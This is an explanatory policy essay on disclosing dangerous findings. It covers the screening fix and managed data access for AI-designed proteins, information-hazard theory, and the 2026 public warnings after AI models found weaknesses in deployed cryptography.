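The repair has held up so far. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested the programs under harder conditions and concluded that, with some further upgrades, they work against the design tools now in wide use. A separate laboratory study with harmless proteins suggested that current design tools may not be good enough to change a protein beyond recognition and keep it working. But the researchers expect screening by similarity to become less effective as design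 tools improve. They want software that predicts what a sequence does, but none is ready for use.

Unscreened orders are probably a bigger problem than the 3% that the updated software misses. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), cites an expert estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. If dangerous orders were spread evenly among suppliers, 20 out of every 100 would go unchecked, while the software would miss two or three of the other 80. Confidential disclosure got the software repaired, but making every supplier use it would take a law like the one Cotton and Klobuchar have proposed.

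### Access to the sensitive data

Deciding what to publish took much longer than the repair. Wittmann said the team spent between a year and a half and two years on the decision. Some of the government agencies and biosecurity experts it consulted thought the potential harm was so great that nobody should ever share such information, while others said nobody could build defences without it. *Science* rejected the first version of the paper because the description was too vague for other scientists to reproduce the work.

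The team then asked whether each item would make harm easier for someone who already had the public AI tools. If not, the item could be published. It sorted the rest into three groups, in increasing order of sensitivity: the redesigned sequences, the same sequences with a record of which ones the software had detected, and the code.

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Geneva, holds this material and decides who may see it. Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the process.

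1. A researcher applies to IBBIS, giving their identity, affiliation and intended use.
2. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the application. Rejected applicants are told why and can respond.
3. Successful applicants sign an agreement that suits the material they asked for and includes a promise of confidentiality.
4. IBBIS can release material to everyone once the risk has fallen. If IBBIS closes, another trusted organisation takes over.

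Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system permanently. *Science* accepted the arrangement and published the paper on 2 October 2025. As far as Horvitz knows, no leading journal had formally endorsed this kind of tiered access before.

Having a safe place for the most sensitive items let the team publish more of everything else. Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS, said in the podcast that the final paper restored a lot of information left out of a draft released in December 2024. She also said readers found even the draft more convincing than earlier warnings about AI and biology because it contained real data. Officials who hear about a dangerous AI model need real data too.

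The system has weaknesses. IBBIS isn't fully independent of the people whose data it guards, because Alexanian co-wrote the paper and Microsoft pays for the programme. Asking where applicants work favours researchers at well-known institutions, although applicants without an affiliation can explain why. The restrictions also do little to stop experts. Jacob Beal, who worked on one of the screening programs, reasoned that there was no point in shutting out people who could repeat the experiment within hours. The restrictions mainly keep less skilled people from getting ready-made results, which is useful but much less important than the repair.

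The 2026 follow-up study uses the same arrangement, keeping its sensitive data at IBBIS, and Alexanian said that other researchers were discussing similar arrangements for their own work. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes applying the same principle to the AI tools themselves, with stricter limits on access to riskier tools. That could work only for tools that aren't yet public.

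### Why one case went better

| | H5N1 papers | AI-designed proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Who was told in private | The NIH and the Dutch government, after press reports | Two DNA suppliers and US officials, then screening specialists and other suppliers |
| Repair | None, only monitoring and vaccine planning | Updated screening software that caught 97% of the likeliest threats |
| Access to the details | No working system, so the journals published them | By application to IBBIS |
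| Length of silence | None for the main result, about nine months for the methods | About nine months before most suppliers heard, 14 before the public did; some data still restricted |

Withholding details works best when the finder can list the people who need them. This was easier for Microsoft's team, because a few companies made the screening software and could repair it for all their customers. The team could give those companies everything they needed without telling anyone else. The bird flu details would have been useful to laboratories in dozens of countries, and some of the governments involved didn't trust one another.

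The team also handled its problem better. Before the press found out, it told the people who could act, and it eventually created a way to share the details instead of only promising one. The silence was easiest to justify until July 2024, while specialists were improving the software. After that, most of the delay came from the argument over what to publish, and Wittmann hopes other teams won't need another year and a half to settle it.

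Unlike most finders, Horvitz could reach chief executives and White House officials directly, and his employer could afford an endowment. A university researcher with the same result might not have known whom to call. For AI findings, governments and developers should choose and fund a body like IBBIS in advance. An evaluator could then publish a general warning and give that body the prompts and answers to share with vetted testers.

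## Announcing a danger to the public

A public warning, even one without details, alerts attackers that there is something to find. It also lets other people protect themselves and ask the developer and the government what they knew and when. Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government had to weigh these effects in December 2026, when they told the public that some cryptography in everyday use was weaker than its users believed.

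### What a warning gives attackers

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. Three of his categories matter here. A data hazard is a specific fact that someone could use, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without the details, such as the idea that splitting atoms could power a bomb. An attention hazard is the danger of drawing attention to information that is already available.

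Talking publicly about a danger can create an attention hazard by alerting attackers to it. Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote in a 1999 memo that his group had noticed chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. A journalist found the memo on a computer in Kabul.

In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras measured how attacks change when a software flaw becomes public. They searched records from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure. Nobody had previously known about the early attacks on 11 of them. The early attacks lasted 312 days on average. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

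These results support arguments both for and against a public warning. Ten months of unnoticed attacks show that silence doesn't protect people once an attacker knows about a flaw. The later increase in attacks shows how many more attackers join in once the flaw is public. But the disclosures in the study generally described the flaw, so the increase is weak evidence of what would follow a warning that left out the details.

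Suppose an announcement multiplies attacks by k and leads a share s of the targets to protect themselves completely. This multiplies the harm by k × (1 − s), so the announcement helps only if s is greater than 1 − 1/k. More than half of the targets have to protect themselves if attacks double, and more than 99% if attacks increase a hundredfold. An automatic software update might come close to 99%, but a slow replacement of equipment won't. If a vague warning increases attacks by only 10%, it helps as long as more than one target in eleven acts on it.

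The formula assumes that attackers would learn nothing new without an announcement. If they would soon have found the same thing themselves, the formula overstates the harm of announcing it.

### What it gives everyone else

Some defences depend on people the finder can reach only through a public announcement. A finder can telephone a few dozen DNA suppliers, but not everyone who runs a website. An announcement also lets people judge how a developer or agency handled the danger. Voters can't object to a government keeping a finding secret for two years if they never hear of it. Published safety rankings of AI models rely on similar public pressure.

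In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe warned AI researchers against simply copying practices from software security. They argued that the effect of publishing depends on conditions that can differ between software flaws and AI research. These include whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it, as well as whether anyone has the resources to look for a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to spread.

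Publishing an ordinary software bug favours defenders, because a patch is easy to distribute. But if a model can imitate anyone's voice on the telephone, nobody can send out an update that stops people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that AI researchers can't assume publication favours defence, not that they should publish less in every case.

### How much to announce

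An announcement can cover four things, and a finder can release some without the others.

| What is announced | What defenders can do | What attackers learn |
|---|---|---|
| That a danger exists | Start preparing, ask questions | That a search may succeed |
| What is affected | Check their own systems and decide what to replace first | Where to search |
| How severe it is | Decide how quickly to act | Whether the effort is worthwhile |
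| How it works | Test their defences and check the claim | The method itself |

In the H5N1 dispute, journalists had reported the danger before any government considered whether to withhold the method. The hardest choice is usually whether to name what is affected, because that information greatly helps both defenders and attackers.

The finder can also announce what isn't affected. This prevents some needless alarm, but each exclusion leaves attackers with fewer places to look.

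### Two attacks published in full

In July 2026, Anthropic was able to publish everything about two attacks on cryptography that Claude Mythos Preview had found. CyberScoop's *Here’s what Anthropic found when it turned Mythos loose on encryption algorithms* describes them.

The first was an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which prove that a message or software update comes from the claimed sender. NIST was considering HAWK as a defense against future quantum computers, which could break much of today's cryptography. HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Working with a human researcher, the model found a hidden symmetry in the grid that halves the effective strength of the key. Each bit of strength doubles an attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits cuts the work from 2^128 steps to 2^64, a factor of about 18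 billion billion. Doubling the key size would compensate, but it would remove much of what made HAWK attractive.

The second attack was on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for scrambling data in transit. The standard version scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers study a seven-round version to see how much safety margin the standard version has. Working mostly by itself, the model made the best known attack on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster. The attack still needs an impossible amount of data and doesn't work against the full ten rounds.

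Anthropic notified HAWK's designers in June and coordinated the release with a NIST mailing list. Neither attack threatened software in use, so publishing the methods put nobody at risk. The people evaluating HAWK needed the methods to judge whether it should become a standard. In July the company asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness with immediate real-world effects, but it did not yet have an answer.

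### The warnings of 2 December

Anthropic and OpenAI say their researchers separately found weaknesses in deployed cryptography while testing unreleased models "in recent months". They say they promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They are keeping the exact dates secret.

The first public sign came on 30 November. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) quotes a report in The Information that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using AI on mathematical problems that might break cryptography. Chen feared that a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

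On the same day, Anthropic published an unrelated theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the new standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic had first shown the result to outside cryptographers and the government. The attack didn't threaten any cryptography in use, but the timing was awkward because two days later the government told people to adopt those standards quickly.

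On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director jointly announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They judged that recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to it. In a separate notice, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the NSA described the discoveries, together with existing concerns about quantum computers, as "a significant threat". It told operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography.

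Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two warnings, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both can be true, because a danger can be too limited to affect most people this year and still be serious for an agency that must protect its secrets for decades. But the agencies didn't explain this, and a hospital administrator who read both notices would have had trouble deciding whether to act that week.

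Eight large companies, including Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the government's call the same day in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, but they gave no technical information either. Garrett (2026) observed in *What do we do with keys?* that some people had taken the NSA's message to mean that all cryptography was broken, others that everything was fine, and others that it depended.

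### How outsiders worked out the likely target

The agencies named no broken algorithm, but the NSA published guidance. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA told operators to find and remove several methods not approved for government use. For systems that couldn't move to the new standards yet, it suggested temporarily using larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys.

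Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who maintains a widely used encryption library, compared the guidance with the NSA's usual advice and published a conclusion within hours. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) identifies the likely target as elliptic-curve cryptography with 256-bit keys, including the P-256 curve, which much of the internet uses.

This kind of cryptography relies on a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse. A computer starts at a known point on a curve and applies a fixed rule a secret number of times to reach another point. Anyone may see both points, but working out the secret number should take about 2^128 steps.

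Valsorda reasoned that the attack must run on ordinary computers, because a new quantum method wouldn't be a significant threat without a big advance in quantum computers, and the NSA mentioned none. The guidance also treated larger curves and large RSA keys as tolerable for a while, but told operators to look for smaller curves.

The inference is plausible but unproven. Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA didn't describe the listed methods as weakened, and that none of them was approved for national security systems anyway. Garrett notes that the agency typically recommends only one method in each broad family, so leaving a method out doesn't mean it is insecure.

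Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, soon confirmed that his company had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that Bruce Schneier updated a blog post on 3 December to say that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. Before the two AI companies spoke publicly on 5 December, Cook (2026) had already asked, in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, how strong 256-bit curves would be if the rumours were true. No agency or AI company has confirmed the rumours.

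Schneier also warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. They may apply it to any method that takes noticeably less work to defeat than its designers intended. A computer that tries a billion billion steps a second would need about 11 trillion years for 2^128 steps, 40,000 years for 2^100, and two weeks for 2^80. Cryptographers could call the method broken in both of the last two cases, but only the last would let someone read a rival's messages. Nobody has published a step count for the December finding, so a person who knows that P-256 is "broken" still doesn't know whether to worry.

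If Valsorda is right, specialists therefore learned what was affected in less than a day. The NSA could hardly have avoided this, because operators needed to know what to replace, and any list of things to replace hints at what is weak. Other developers of dangerous AI models will face the same problem. For example, if DNA suppliers suddenly changed their screening for one family of toxins, an attentive biologist could guess why.

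### Reassurance from London and the companies

On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was real and concerned algorithms in use, not the lattice methods in Anthropic's paper. He wouldn't name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. According to Martin, Whitehouse expected only states to be able to exploit the discovery and said people generally shouldn't worry about their bank accounts. The prime minister's office agreed with the NSA's assessment and described the danger as neither imminent nor pervasive, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

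The Financial Times identified the two companies that day. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they confirmed it on 5 December. In a joint statement, the companies said the weaknesses didn't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. They named no algorithm and said they would not publish their methods. This was the clearest public account so far, mostly because it ruled things out, but it came three days after the warning.

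By then investors had already reacted to the warnings. Bitcoin relies on elliptic curves to prove that an owner has authorised a payment. According to The Rupture Brief, its price fell from about $59,600 at Tuesday's close, the day before the warnings, to about $43,300 on Saturday. It rose by about $1,400 within three minutes of the companies' statement but lost the gain by mid-afternoon.

The warning was vague, but a precise one might have made bitcoin's price fall further. If the attack does affect bitcoin's curve, the lower price partly reflects a real danger. If it doesn't, investors lost a great deal of money because nobody would say bitcoin was unaffected. Some owners took precautions. Tsai quotes a CoinDesk report that four wallets from bitcoin's first year, inactive since then, each moved 50 bitcoins to newer and safer addresses on Thursday.

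### Moving to different mathematics

The only lasting remedy is to replace the affected cryptography with methods based on different mathematics. NIST had already standardised some of these to withstand quantum computers, and the replacement was under way, which made this an unusually good time to find such a weakness. Whitehouse said post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people whose devices update automatically would get it without doing anything.

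The rest will take years. In June, President Trump ordered federal agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum encryption by 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by 2031. Agencies have until 2035 to finish, according to Matishak and Martin. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) describes a pilot project that runs until the end of 2027. Whitehouse kept Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems at the end of 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned.

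The two companies, which know what they found, gave themselves about seven months, while most operators who don't know what was found still have deadlines four or more years away. NIST has promised a faster timetable, which should narrow the gap.

Waiting does extra harm in cryptography because, according to the NSA, adversaries are already storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. Moving to new encryption in 2030 won't protect a medical record that somebody copied in 2026. An attacker who can forge a digital signature can also make a malicious program look like a genuine update, so operators have to replace signatures before forgery becomes practical.

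### Whether the companies and agencies told too little

Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, has made the fullest case against the secrecy. NIST, which is responsible for civilian cryptographic standards, published only a short notice on 3 December that named no algorithm. Soghoian understands that the experts who know more have promised to keep quiet and would risk losing access to further information if they spoke. The public therefore had to rely on hints from people who might or might not have been briefed.

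An announcement that doesn't name the broken algorithm makes it harder for operators to decide what to replace first. Suppose a hospital has 400 devices, half relying on RSA and half on P-256, and can afford to replace 100 of them this year. If P-256 is the weak one, replacing 100 RSA devices first would leave all 200 vulnerable devices in use. The NSA's guidance helps a little, but its main audience is the operators of classified and military networks. Soghoian also worries that panic will lead to rushed upgrades, which can take important systems down.

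Other governments had less warning too. Britain heard from its American partner, presumably after Washington did, but Whitehouse didn't say when. Anthropic and OpenAI mention reporting to the US government and no other. Allies with weaker intelligence ties to Washington may have learned from the press, though their banks and hospitals use the same cryptography.

Soghoian's most serious question is whether the NSA already knew, because an earlier warning could have allowed a slower and cheaper migration. There is no public evidence that it knew. Soghoian adds that the government's process for deciding whether to reveal flaws it discovers favours secrecy, and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography.

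Defenders of the secrecy can point out that the advice doesn't depend on the missing details, because the remedy is to move to NIST's new standards whichever algorithm is weak. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, said people were reading too much into the advisories and described the move as a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that some experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to move quickly. Publishing the method would give every attacker a tool against systems that won't adopt the new standards for years.

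The companies were right to withhold the method and support a public warning. No private list could have included everyone who uses the affected cryptography, and the warning came with a remedy that people could begin using at once. Withholding the algorithm's name was reasonable on 2 December, but the case for it was weak a day later because the people most capable of building an attack had by then read Valsorda's analysis. If that analysis was correct, the continued silence mostly kept the name from hospitals and small companies that don't employ cryptographers. If it was wrong, a one-line correction would have spared them from replacing the wrong things first.

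A public warning about a biological capability would be harder to justify on the same grounds, because most people could not act on it and the developer could tell DNA suppliers privately. Its main benefit would be accountability, and the developer could provide most of that by disclosing the finding after the suppliers had improved their screening.

### Who will decide about the next finding

The US government may soon have more say over such announcements. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story based on two anonymous sources, reports that the NSA is considering a rule that would give it the first look at any significant code-breaking result from AI. The agency may also require US security clearances for sensitive cryptography research at AI companies and limit what their customers can do. The sources said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic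 had already paused such research at the agency's request, Anthropic since October. It isn't clear whether the proposals would be binding.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when" because it has a strong interest in encryption. Officials also worry that China could steal the research and use it to break encryption, according to an Axios report cited in *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk* (Alspach, 2026).

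Soghoian replied that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math", because foreign companies can do the research that American ones may not. In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, published by a Washington think tank, Castro (2026) argues that limits on finding weaknesses could leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar point even while withholding their own results. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

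The pause gives close rivals time to catch up. One of Reuters' sources said it had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. A model equally good at general mathematics wouldn't necessarily find the same weakness, but its developer now knows that it exists. If those estimates are right, a comparable Chinese model could exist before Anthropic and OpenAI have finished protecting their own systems.

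The case for controlling announcements is stronger than the case for pausing research. A government needs time to check a finding and warn the operators most at risk before the public hears of it. But the NSA shouldn't be the only agency to receive findings early, because it has an interest in using them for spying. NIST should receive each finding on the same day, because it sets the standards that hospitals and banks follow and would have to tell them what to replace.
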